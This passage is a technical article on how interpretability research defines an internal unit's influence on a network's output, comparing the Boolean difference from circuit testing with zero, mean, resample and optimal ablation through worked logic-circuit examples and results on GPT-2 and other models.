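# How to define the influence of a unit inside a neural network: observability, ablation and activation patching

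## What it means for an internal unit to influence the output

A neural network computes its output through a chain of simpler calculations, each using numbers produced by earlier ones. Anyone with a copy of the network can read and change these intermediate numbers. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks learn and why they behave as they do, depends heavily on this access. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines the internal computations rather than inputs and outputs alone.

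Much of this work ends in a claim that some internal part of a network influences some output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why such claims matter. A language model might refuse a request because of an internal representation of toxicity, or because of one that only detects the mention of a particular demographic group. Both kinds of model could pass the same tests, but the one that relies on the toxicity representation is much more likely to behave well on untested requests. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out which representation influences the output.

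Researchers define a unit's influence on the output in different ways. Designers of digital circuits ask whether flipping an internal signal would flip the output, which they calculate using the Boolean difference. Interpretability researchers more often use ablation, which replaces a unit's value with one meant to remove its information, or activation patching, which replaces it with the value the same unit took on another input. All three methods compare the output with and without a change to the unit's value, but they can give different results for the same unit.

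### Units, interventions and the downstream function

A *unit* is any internal part whose value we can read and overwrite. In a digital circuit, a unit is a logic gate. In a neural network, it may be a neuron, which holds a single number, or an attention head, which produces a list of numbers. Attention heads are components of transformers, the networks behind current language models, and carry information from one position in a text to another. We write h for the unit and h(x) for its value when the network runs on input x.

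To intervene on h, we run the network on x, set the unit to some value v in place of h(x), and recompute everything that depends on the unit. All other calculations keep the values they had on x. The *downstream function* g(x, v) gives the resulting output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the same operation for causal models in general and calls it a hard intervention. It replaces the rule for computing a variable with a constant value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The paper also notes that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network exactly, which they cannot do with brains or the weather.

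Setting v equal to h(x) changes nothing, so g(x, h(x)) is the network's ordinary output. g needs x as well as v because the input usually also reaches the output by routes that bypass the unit. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) split a network into two functions, one that maps the input to the values of a whole layer and one that maps those values to the output. The second function doesn't need x because it receives the entire layer. When the intervention changes only one unit, the rest of the layer still carries information from x, so g must include x.

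If g(x, v) does not change with v on any input, the unit has no influence under any of the definitions. For a logic gate, a sensible minimum criterion for influence is that some input and some pair of values give different outputs. This criterion is probably too weak to be useful for a neuron that can hold any real number, because almost any connected neuron will change the output if someone sets it to a large enough value.

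### A running example

A circuit with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1. The unit is h = a AND b, which equals 1 only when a and b are both 1. The output is y = h OR c, which equals 1 when at least one of h and c is 1. Forcing the unit to v gives

g(x, v) = v OR c, where x = (a, b, c).

| a | b | c | h = a AND b | y = h OR c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
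| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On input (1, 1, 0), the unit h is 1 and the output y is 1. Forcing h to 0 changes the output to 0 OR 0, which is 0. On input (1, 1, 1), the same replacement leaves the output at 1 because c is 1. Whether h influences y therefore depends on the inputs and the replacement value, even in a circuit of two gates.

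### Influence and correlation

The table also shows that h and y are correlated. In both rows where h is 1, y is 1, but y is 1 in only half of the six rows where h is 0. Someone who watched the circuit run on random inputs could therefore use h to predict y. Now add a spare gate that also computes a AND b but whose output leads nowhere. Its column in the table would match the column for h exactly, so no record of the circuit's values, however long, could distinguish the two gates. An intervention can distinguish them, because forcing h to 0 on input (1, 1, 0) changes y, while forcing the spare gate to 0 does not.

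Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network with the same defect to show that a *probe* can accurately recover information from a unit that doesn't affect the output. A probe is a separate model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a unit's value. The network adds three whole numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0 before summing. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet setting that unit to any other value would leave the output at 6.

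Trained networks show the same gap, though less clearly. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model does not need for its task, as recounted in *Before the Choice* (2026). *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that removing a property from a network's internal values need not hurt performance much, even when a probe had decoded that property well.

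Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a heavy weight in one published truthfulness probe was a poor guide to which features would change the answers of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's values down into many separate features, and ranked the features both by their weight in the probe and by how sharply the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, against 6 per cent for equally large sets that ranked high for the probe alone and 1 per cent for random sets. The difference between the first two shrank to 10.5 against 5.9 per cent when they averaged over five resamples of the data. Some difference was to be expected, because they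 had selected the overlapping features partly for their effect on the output.

A pattern decoded from a model's internal vectors may not explain how the model produces its output. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied small language models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps as hidden vectors instead of written text. Earlier researchers had decoded from these vectors what resembled a systematic search through a graph, and had taken it as evidence of how the models reason. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the recurrent mechanism supposed to produce it. They then deleted the vectors. In a model called Coconut, accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, while accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent. Because other parts of the model might have compensated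 for the deletion, they also restored the original vectors in runs on a different prompt. On the graph task, this recovered none of the original behaviour.

A large activation is not a reliable sign that a unit influences the output. Leino and colleagues built classifiers for single image categories by keeping only selected units in one layer of VGG16, an image-recognition network. Their chainsaw classifier recognized 71 per cent of chainsaw images when it was made from the most influential units, but only 21 per cent when it was made from the most active ones.

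### Three choices in every definition

An intervention on one input yields two outputs, g(x, h(x)) and g(x, v). Barez and colleagues turn them into an effect by subtraction, which in terms of the downstream function is

effect(x) = M(g(x, h(x))) − M(g(x, v)),

where M is some rule that converts an output into a single number. Mueller and colleagues use the same expression under its name from causal statistics, the indirect effect. Before the formula can support a statement about the unit, somebody has to decide on v, on M, and on what to do with the results from many different inputs.

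The definitions differ most visibly in the replacement value. A two-valued unit can only be set to 0 or 1, but a neuron can take a continuum of values. Researchers have used zero, the neuron's mean over a dataset, its value on some other input, and random noise, among others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, even though it may look like the natural way to switch one off. The choice affects results. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a method that ablates attention heads one at a time in GPT-2 small, an early language model, scored 0.603 with zero as the replacement, 0.753 with the mean, 0.691 with values sampled from other runs, and 0.699 with Gaussian noise.

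One can compare the two outputs by whether the predicted label changes, how far the *logits* move (the raw scores that a network gives each possible answer before it converts them to probabilities), or how much the *loss* rises (typically the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer). These measures can rank the same effects differently. Suppose a network has two possible answers, and replacing a unit's value cuts the correct answer's lead from 3 logits to 0.5 on one input and from 0.2 to −0.2 on another. The label changes only on the second input, but the lead shrinks about six times as much on the first. The loss also rises more on the first input, from 0.05 to 0.47, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 on the second. A fall in the lead from 10 to 7 would be a larger change in logits than either of these, but it would raise the loss by less than 0.001.

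The comparison also determines what the result measures. Leino and colleagues distinguish a network's score for "cat" from its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". A unit that responds to fur might affect the "cat" score but hardly change the difference between the two. Some researchers report several measures rather than relying on one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses the divergence between two probability distributions, the average probability of the correct word, and how often that word is among the top one, five or ten predictions.

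Finally, researchers usually want a single result that summarizes a unit's effects across many inputs. The common solution is to average the effects, but effects with opposite signs can cancel. If a unit raises M by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Barez and colleagues define another summary, behavioural coverage, as the share of inputs on which the size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 1, the same unit has a coverage of 100 per cent. A researcher can also keep the full set of inputs on which the output changed instead of summarizing. With all three approaches, the result depends on which inputs are tested, as the contrast between graph problems and arithmetic in Coconut shows.

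Published definitions differ on these choices. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets units to their mean over a dataset, applies a task metric and averages the results. Leino and colleagues take the slope of the output with respect to the unit at its current value, without replacing that value. This slope is the limit of the effect per unit of change as the replacement value v approaches the current value h(x).

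| Definition | Replacement value | Comparison of outputs | Combination over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, distributional influence | h(x) plus a vanishingly small change | any differentiable score, such as one class minus another | average over a chosen distribution |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mean ablation | mean over a dataset | a task metric | average over a dataset |
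| Tiwari and colleagues, flip rate | zero for each selected feature | whether the answer flips between "True" and "False" | share of statements |
| Barez and colleagues, behavioural coverage | any stated reference value | any single-number metric | share of inputs at or above a threshold |

Two researchers who fill in this table differently can study the same unit without error and reach opposite conclusions about whether it matters. The risk is greater when the claim concerns a *circuit*, a group of connected units that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) observes that this test shows how much performance the circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on it, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. A high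 score therefore doesn't tell a developer whether deleting the circuit would eliminate a dangerous behaviour.

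## Influence as observability: the Boolean difference from circuit theory

Designers of digital circuits can define influence without choosing a replacement value, because the only alternative to a logic gate's current value is the opposite one. The circuit's output also has only two values, so they don't need a metric to compare the two results. On this view, a unit influences the output on a given input exactly when flipping the unit would flip the output.

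The *Boolean difference* expresses this as a formula. For a unit h on an input x, it is

D(x) = g(x, 0) XOR g(x, 1),

where XOR gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they are the same. The *observability set* of h contains every input on which D(x) is 1. In the running example the output is y = h OR c, so

D(x) = (0 OR c) XOR (1 OR c) = c XOR 1 = NOT c.

The unit is therefore observable on the four of the eight inputs that have c = 0: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). On the other four, c = 1 makes the output 1 whatever the value of h. The inputs a and b do not appear in the formula because they affect the output only through h. On (0, 0, 0), for example, h is 0, and it counts as influential because changing it to 1 would change the output from 0 to 1.

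The Boolean difference also does not depend on which of the unit's two states is labelled 1. Suppose we rebuild the circuit with an inverted gate, k = NOT (a AND b), and undo the inversion in the next step, y = (NOT k) OR c. Forcing h to 0 in the original circuit changes the output on one input. Forcing k to 0 in the new circuit changes it on three, although the two circuits compute the same function in nearly the same way. The Boolean difference is NOT c in both. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Fast Exact NPN Classification with Influence-aided Canonical Form*. They define a variable's influence as the number of inputs on which its Boolean difference is 1, and show that inverting any input variable or the output does not change this number.

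Because of this symmetry, the Boolean difference gives no direction. It is 1 whether the output rises or falls when the unit rises, and training a network requires knowing which. Nguyen (2024), in *Boolean Variation and Boolean Logic BackPropagation*, therefore replaces the Boolean derivative with a signed "variation" for networks whose weights and activations are all true or false. The variation is true for a change from false to true, false for the reverse, and 0 for no change. The training procedure uses it to decide whether to keep or invert each weight.

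### Origins and other meanings of the word

Engineers developed the Boolean difference to analyse errors in hardware. Sellers, Hsiao and Bearnson (1968), in *Analyzing Errors with the Boolean Difference*, defined it and used it to work out how errors affect the outputs of logic circuits. Their examples covered error detection, redundant logic and the generation of test sequences. Mathur (1972), in *A Survey of and an Introduction to Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, credits them with first applying it to fault diagnosis, and notes that Akers had described it in 1959. By 1972, programs based on the method could handle circuits with up to fifty input and output variables.

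"Observability" has a different meaning in control theory, where a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and its outputs over time. If y = h XOR c, flipping h always flips y, so h is observable on every input in the circuit-testing sense. But someone who sees only that y is 1 cannot tell whether h is 1 and c is 0, or h is 0 and c is 1.

People who run software, including AI models, also use "observability" to mean the ability to record and inspect a system's internal signals. Being able to read a signal doesn't show whether it influences the output. For example, we can read the value of the spare gate that computes a AND b, but its observability set is empty because its output isn't connected to anything.

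### How a change passes through gates

A change in h reaches the output only if every gate on the way lets it through. For a gate with two inputs, let v be the input that changes and w the other. Applying the definition to each type of gate gives a simple condition on w.

| Gate | Output when v = 0 | Output when v = 1 | Boolean difference | The change passes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v AND w | 0 | w | w | w = 1 |
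| v OR w | w | 1 | NOT w | w = 0 |
| v XOR w | w | NOT w | 1 | always |

If only one path leads from the unit to the output, the Boolean difference of the whole path is the product of these conditions. Suppose the running example had another gate, making the final output z = (h OR c) AND d. A change in h passes the OR gate when c is 0 and the AND gate when d is 1. The Boolean difference is therefore (NOT c) AND d, and h is observable on 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

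This shortcut can fail in both directions when a path splits and later rejoins, which engineers call reconvergence. Consider first

y = (h AND c) XOR (h AND d).

When c and d are both 1, a change in h passes through both AND gates and flips both inputs of the XOR gate, so the output stays at 0. The Boolean difference is c XOR d, which is 0 here even though either path alone would carry the change to the output.

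The opposite error occurs with

y = (h OR c) AND (h OR d).

Let h, c and d all be 0. Changing h to 1 sets both inputs of the final AND gate to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1. But multiplying the conditions along each path gives 0 for both paths, because the change gets through each OR gate and then reaches the AND gate, where the input from the other path is 0. If h had started at 1, the same calculation would have shown both paths open, even though the Boolean difference does not depend on the unit's starting value.

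Mathur gives the rule that corrects the mistake. If both inputs of an AND gate, A and B, depend on the unit, then

D(A AND B) = (A AND D(B)) XOR (B AND D(A)) XOR (D(A) AND D(B)).

The first two terms give the conditions under which changing one input alone changes the output. The third covers the case where both inputs change. In the last example, A and B are 0 while D(A) and D(B) are 1, so the rule gives 0 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 1, which is correct. OR gates need a similar third term.

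Applying the definition to the circuit as a whole, without considering paths, also avoids the problem. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (Mishchenko and Brayton, 2007) compares the circuit with an imaginary copy that has an inverter directly after the gate in question. The gate is observable on a given input if at least one output differs between the two, so the definition also covers circuits with several outputs. For large circuits, Mishchenko and Brayton run the comparison on a "window" of a few levels of logic around the gate. They include nearby paths that split and rejoin because they consider this reconvergence a main reason why a gate's value sometimes makes no difference.

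### Stuck-at faults

The Boolean difference takes on a concrete meaning when engineers use it to detect hardware failures. In the most common failure model in 1972, according to Mathur, any line in a circuit could become permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Each of n lines is then either working, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, which makes 3ⁿ combinations, or 19,683 for a circuit with nine lines. If at most one line can be faulty, there are only 2n + 1 combinations, or 19 for the same circuit, which is why engineers often consider one fault at a time.

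To detect that h is stuck at 0, a tester needs an input that meets two conditions. The healthy unit must have the value 1, since otherwise the fault changes nothing. The unit must also be observable, or the wrong value will never show up in the output. The inputs that work are those on which

h(x) AND D(x) = 1.

In the running example, a test for stuck-at-0 must satisfy a AND b AND NOT c, so (1, 1, 0) is the only one. A test for stuck-at-1 must have h(x) = 0 and an observable unit, so (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) all work. These two sets of tests are the change sets for forcing h to 0 and to 1, respectively. They never overlap, because h has only one value on each input, and their union is the observability set.

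Finding both tests is straightforward for one of the circuit's inputs. As Mathur points out, the input's Boolean difference does not depend on its own value, so a tester can find one setting of the other inputs that makes it observable and then try both 0 and 1. The tester has less freedom with an internal gate, because the same inputs determine both the gate's value and whether it is observable.

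Sometimes the two conditions conflict. If h is still a AND b but the output is now y = h OR a, the unit is observable whenever a is 0, which is half of all inputs. But h can be 1 only when a is 1, so no input can reveal that h is stuck at 0. A designer could therefore replace the gate with a constant 0 without changing the output. *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution* (Lee, Riener and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if a gate in a circuit is never observable while it has a particular value, a designer can replace it with the opposite constant without changing any output.

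An observability set shows where the output is sensitive to the unit, but the circuit may not need the unit there. When a is 0 in the last example, the output depends on h being 0, but a wire fixed at 0 would work just as well. Switching h to 1 while a is 0 also creates a combination that no input produces in a working circuit. A test engineer has good reason to care about such combinations because faults produce them, but someone explaining how the working circuit computes its answers has less reason to.

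### Don't-cares in logic synthesis

Circuit designers also use the inputs on which a unit has no influence. Lee and colleagues define an *observability don't-care* of a gate as an input on which the outputs stay the same when the gate's value is inverted. In the running example, these are the four inputs with c = 1. In logic synthesis, the automated design of circuits from a specification, a program can give the gate any value on such inputs, which may let it use a simpler gate. Suppose h were a AND NOT c, and the output were still h OR c. When c is 1, the value of h doesn't affect the output, so the program can replace a AND NOT c with a. This removes a gate without changing the output on any input.

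A *satisfiability don't-care* is a combination of input values that a gate never receives. It depends on the logic that feeds the gate, whereas an observability don't-care depends on what happens after the gate. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AND gate and an OR gate that share the same two inputs. The AND gate can never output 1 while the OR gate outputs 0, so a later gate that reads both will never receive that pair, and the designer can leave its response to the pair unspecified.

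Mishchenko and Brayton measured how much a program can simplify a circuit by using both kinds. They compared an older method, which uses only a restricted set of don't-cares, with one that finds all of them for each gate, and counted the literals (appearances of variables in the circuit's formulas) that remained. On a benchmark circuit called dalu, the older method reduced the count from 2,976 to 2,140, and the complete method reduced it to 1,741. On another circuit, k2, the complete method only reduced the count from 2,928 to 2,663. Part of these reductions came from other simplifications that both programs carried out. Still, the results suggest that circuits can contain many inputs on which individual gates have no influence, and that the number varies widely between circuits.

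A program cannot safely use the don't-cares of several gates at once, because each gate's don't-cares are calculated with the other gates fixed. Mishchenko and Brayton therefore change one gate at a time and recalculate before changing the next.

### Neural networks as logic circuits

A neuron that can hold any real number has no single opposite value, so the Boolean difference does not apply to it directly. It does apply to networks whose units have only two values. Several research groups have built such networks or converted existing ones to this form, usually for faster and cheaper hardware rather than interpretability.

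In an early example, *NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits while restricting the neurons in the hidden layers to two values. Each neuron between two such layers is then a Boolean function, which a truth table can describe completely. For a neuron with 100 inputs, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, far too many to write out. *NullaNet* therefore recorded only the rows that occurred when the network ran on its training data, treated the rest as don't-cares, and used standard logic-design software to find a small circuit that matched the recorded rows.

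Nazemi and colleagues checked only whether a combination of inputs had appeared in training, not whether a change in a neuron would alter the predicted digit, so these don't-cares have nothing to do with observability. They are not strictly satisfiability don't-cares either, because a combination missing from the training data may still occur later. Guo (2025) makes the same criticism in *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs*, noting that the method cannot guarantee that the circuit will match the original neuron on unseen inputs. A later system, LogicNets, avoided the problem by giving each neuron so few inputs that its designers could list every row of the neuron's truth table.

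The conversion lowered accuracy only slightly. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, restricting the neurons to two values lowered accuracy from 98.27 to 96.89 per cent. Replacing the second and third hidden layers with logic then raised it to 97.01 per cent. In a convolutional network, the corresponding figures were 99.00, 98.21 and 97.92 per cent. The logic may usually have given the same values as the original neurons, even on new images. Or it may often have given different values, but on inputs where those neurons were not observable. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

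Li, Fan and colleagues invoke observability don't-cares in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026). They converted two small transformers, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, into circuits that sort tweets into four emotions. At every layer, each token (a word or part of a word) is in one of a limited number of states. Attention heads compare tokens using short codes and lookup tables instead of multiplications. Each head then selects tokens either by "order selection", which keeps those with scores close to the highest, or by "rule selection", which applies a learned logical rule. Further rules of the form "if these conditions hold, move to this state" determine each token's state in the next layer. After the last layer, every condition that holds adds a whole number of votes to each emotion, and the circuit chooses the emotion with the most votes.

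Li and colleagues replaced the neural layers with logic one at a time, starting from the output, and retrained the remaining layers after each replacement to work with the new logic. This order meant that when they converted a layer, they already knew which of its distinctions the circuit above would use. They merged states that this circuit hardly distinguished, and classed the lost distinctions as observability don't-cares. Mishchenko and Brayton had also found that working backwards from the outputs gave the largest savings, though only as a rule of thumb.

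The term is looser here than in circuit design. Li and colleagues judged whether a distinction mattered by running the circuit on data, rather than by calculating a Boolean difference for each unit, and "hardly" allows for some cases in which it did matter. They also fitted the circuit only to training tweets that the original network had classified correctly (3,032 of 3,257 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT). A distinction that did not matter on those tweets could still matter on other inputs.

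The finished circuits were only moderately faithful to the networks they replaced. Li and colleagues compared them with a model that sums a weight for each word piece and ignores relations between words.

| | Accuracy, DistilGPT2 | Agreement with DistilGPT2 | Accuracy, BERT | Agreement with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
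| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Word-piece model | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

With order selection, the circuits agreed with the original networks only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the word-piece model did. With rule selection, they agreed less often. The order-selection circuits had a larger advantage on tweets from other tasks, where the one for DistilGPT2 matched the original network 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for the word-piece model. Li and colleagues tested the method on a single classification task and estimated the circuits' speed with design software. They verified that the hardware description reproduces the circuit bit for bit, which does not show that it matches the neural network.

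The Boolean difference can give an exact answer for a unit of such a circuit, but that answer is not exact for the units inside DistilGPT2, because the circuit and the network disagree on about three test tweets in ten.

An example from Li and colleagues also shows a weakness in the definition. For a tweet that begins "So exhausted I could cry", the DistilGPT2 circuit chose sadness over joy by 1,909 votes. Seventy-three conditions held at the final step, and the strongest of them added 127 votes for sadness and took 57 away from joy. Switching it off would reduce sadness's lead by 184 votes, to 1,725. Switching off the three strongest together would still leave a lead of 1,438. By the Boolean difference, none of the three has any influence on the choice for this tweet, even though the circuit makes that choice only by adding up such votes.

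## Influence as the effect of removing a unit: ablation

Ablation defines a unit's influence as how much worse the network does once the unit's information is gone. It can therefore measure partial contributions. For example, switching off the strongest condition in the tweet circuit cut sadness's lead without changing the choice.

Defining influence by ablation lets the researcher choose the task, so the result concerns the behaviour they want to explain. The unit can take more than two values, and the same procedure works for a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or any group of these. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, frame the underlying question as a counterfactual, asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component.

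According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced the method of ablating attention heads in 2019, when they removed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. A small group of heads can still matter a great deal. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41 per cent, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent.

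### Four replacement values

Let L measure how far the output after an intervention is from the network's ordinary output. The *ablation loss gap* is its average over the inputs of a task:

Δ = E[L(g(x, v), g(x, h(x)))],

where E means the average over inputs x, and over v as well if v is random. Li and Janson use the divergence between the two probability distributions as L, so Δ is never negative. If L measured the distance from the correct answer instead, removing a unit could appear to help.

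The four common kinds of ablation differ only in v.

| Ablation | Replacement value v | What remains of the unit's behaviour | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing | its average level and all variation |
| Mean | E[h(x′)] | its average level | all variation around the average |
| Resample | h(x′), with x′ drawn independently of x | the range and frequency of its values | the link between its value and x |
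| Optimal | the constant a that minimizes E[L(g(x, a), g(x, h(x)))] | whatever level harms the output least | all variation |

All four leave the network's weights and the calculations before the unit unchanged. They replace h(x) with a value that is independent of x, which Li and Janson call total ablation. Adding random noise to h(x) is a partial ablation, because the sum still contains some information about x.

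*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by writing a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a unit has the value 5 on every input of a task. Mean, resample and optimal ablation will all give a loss gap of zero, even if the network would fail completely without that constant 5. Zero ablation would reveal this dependence, which should count as influence if the researcher wants to measure the unit's total contribution, but not if they want to measure only the information it carries about each input.

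### The running example

As the tests for stuck-at faults showed, zero ablation of h = a AND b changes the output y = h OR c on one of the eight inputs, (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0), and forcing h to 1 changes it on three. If all inputs are equally likely and L is 1 when the output changes and 0 otherwise, the loss gaps are 1/8 and 3/8, so the optimal constant is 0.

For resample ablation, h is 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so the replacement is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise:

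Δ = 3/4 × 1/8 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 3/16.

Mean ablation would set h to 1/4, which an OR gate cannot accept. We can extend the gate to fractions by defining v OR c as v + c − vc, and use the squared difference between outputs as L. When c is 1, the output is still 1 for any v. When c is 0, the output equals v, so

Δ(v) = (3v² + (1 − v)²) / 8.

This gives 1/8 at v = 0 and 3/8 at v = 1, as before, but only 3/32 at the mean, v = 1/4, which is the optimal constant for this loss. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal whenever L is the squared difference and the output is a linear function of the unit whose coefficients are independent of the unit's value. Most networks are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

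Zero ablation is the only one of the four ablations that depends on which state of the gate we label 1. Inverting the gate, as with k in the previous section, raises the loss gap under zero ablation from 1/8 to 3/8. With optimal ablation, the constant changes from 0 to 1 and the loss gap stays at 1/8.

### Missing information and misleading values

Li and Janson argue that a measured loss usually mixes two effects, *deletion* and *spoofing*. In deletion, the rest of the network no longer receives the information the unit carried about x. In spoofing, the replacement value gives the rest of the network false information. The network may then treat x as some other input, or the false information may conflict with the information from other units and produce internal values unlike any that occurred in training.

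A classifier that must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one unit illustrates the difference between removing a unit's information and replacing it with wrong information. If the unit's information is missing, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the unit's value from the other input instead, it assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Only the smaller loss measures the value of the missing information.

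Every total ablation deletes all the information the unit conveys about x, so missing information cannot explain why one constant gives a lower loss than another. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing and therefore choose the constant with the lowest loss. They also prove that no random replacement independent of x can give a lower loss. The loss of such a replacement is a weighted average of the losses for individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. In the example, 3/16 is a weighted average of 1/8 and 3/8.

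The proof does not establish that deletion causes all of the remaining loss. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a unit always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no value that means "unknown". They also accept that a well-chosen constant might lower the loss by activating a mechanism that the intact network did not use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but they don't test it.

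### Experiments with optimal ablation

Li and Janson first compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people, then name one of them again as giving something away, and leave the model to supply the recipient. They separately ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the layers between rounds of attention). To find the optimal constant, they started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names.

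| Ablation | Average loss gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the loss gap from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the gap from zero ablation, 33 per cent of that from mean ablation and 18 per cent of that from resampling. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the loss gap measured by the older methods on this task was damage from the replacement value. The correlations are weaker evidence, because counterfactual ablation is only one way of measuring importance.

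Li and Janson then looked for circuits by keeping some of the model's 32,491 connections and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 per cent lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. Some advantage was expected, because they trained the replacement constants to reduce this loss. The comparison with a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand is more informative. Under the other three methods, an automatic search found circuits that were no larger than the manual one but had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower. If the manual circuit does contain the important parts, as Li and Janson think, its poor scores under the older methods came mostly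 from the replacement values.

Li and Janson also studied where GPT-2-XL, a larger model, retrieves facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. The usual method adds noise to the words that name the subject, then restores parts of the original run to see which bring back the answer. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimized constant and tested it on prompts they had not used for training. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 12.3 per cent, and the constant lowered it to 8.7 per cent. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The constant thus concentrated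 the effect in fewer layers, although Li and Janson leave open whether this would help in editing the facts.

Finally, they used constants to read a model's prediction before the model has finished computing. They replaced the outputs of all later attention layers at the last word with constants, so that the prediction could use only information that had already reached that word. In GPT-2-XL, the loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35. The tuned lens, which trains a linear map to translate early values into late ones, didn't achieve a loss that low at any layer.

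### Adoption and independent tests

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct independent test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used a fast approximation to rate every connection in a model, with mean, optimal or counterfactual values as replacements, and measured how far the resulting circuits departed from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is the best score. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, the scores were 0.29 for means, 0.30 for optimal constants and 0.03 for counterfactual values. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, they were 0.21, 0.11 and 0.07, in the same order.

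Mueller and colleagues point out that the evaluation used counterfactual replacements, which favours circuits found in the same way. They also tested a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the true connections highest. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where higher is better. These results give little reason to prefer optimal constants to means for finding circuits. However, Mueller and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the constants together with the circuit, as Li and Janson had done, so they tested a version that needed less computation. They also report that optimal ablation takes impractically long as models grow.

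Other researchers have adopted the method and simplified it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses it to prune small transformers before translating them into programs, and learns a single constant for each component that applies at every position in the text. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the search for a constant by approximating the loss with a quadratic function. If s(x) is the slope of the loss at the unit's current value and k(x) is its curvature, the best constant under this approximation is

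a = (Σ k(x)h(x) − Σ s(x)) / Σ k(x),

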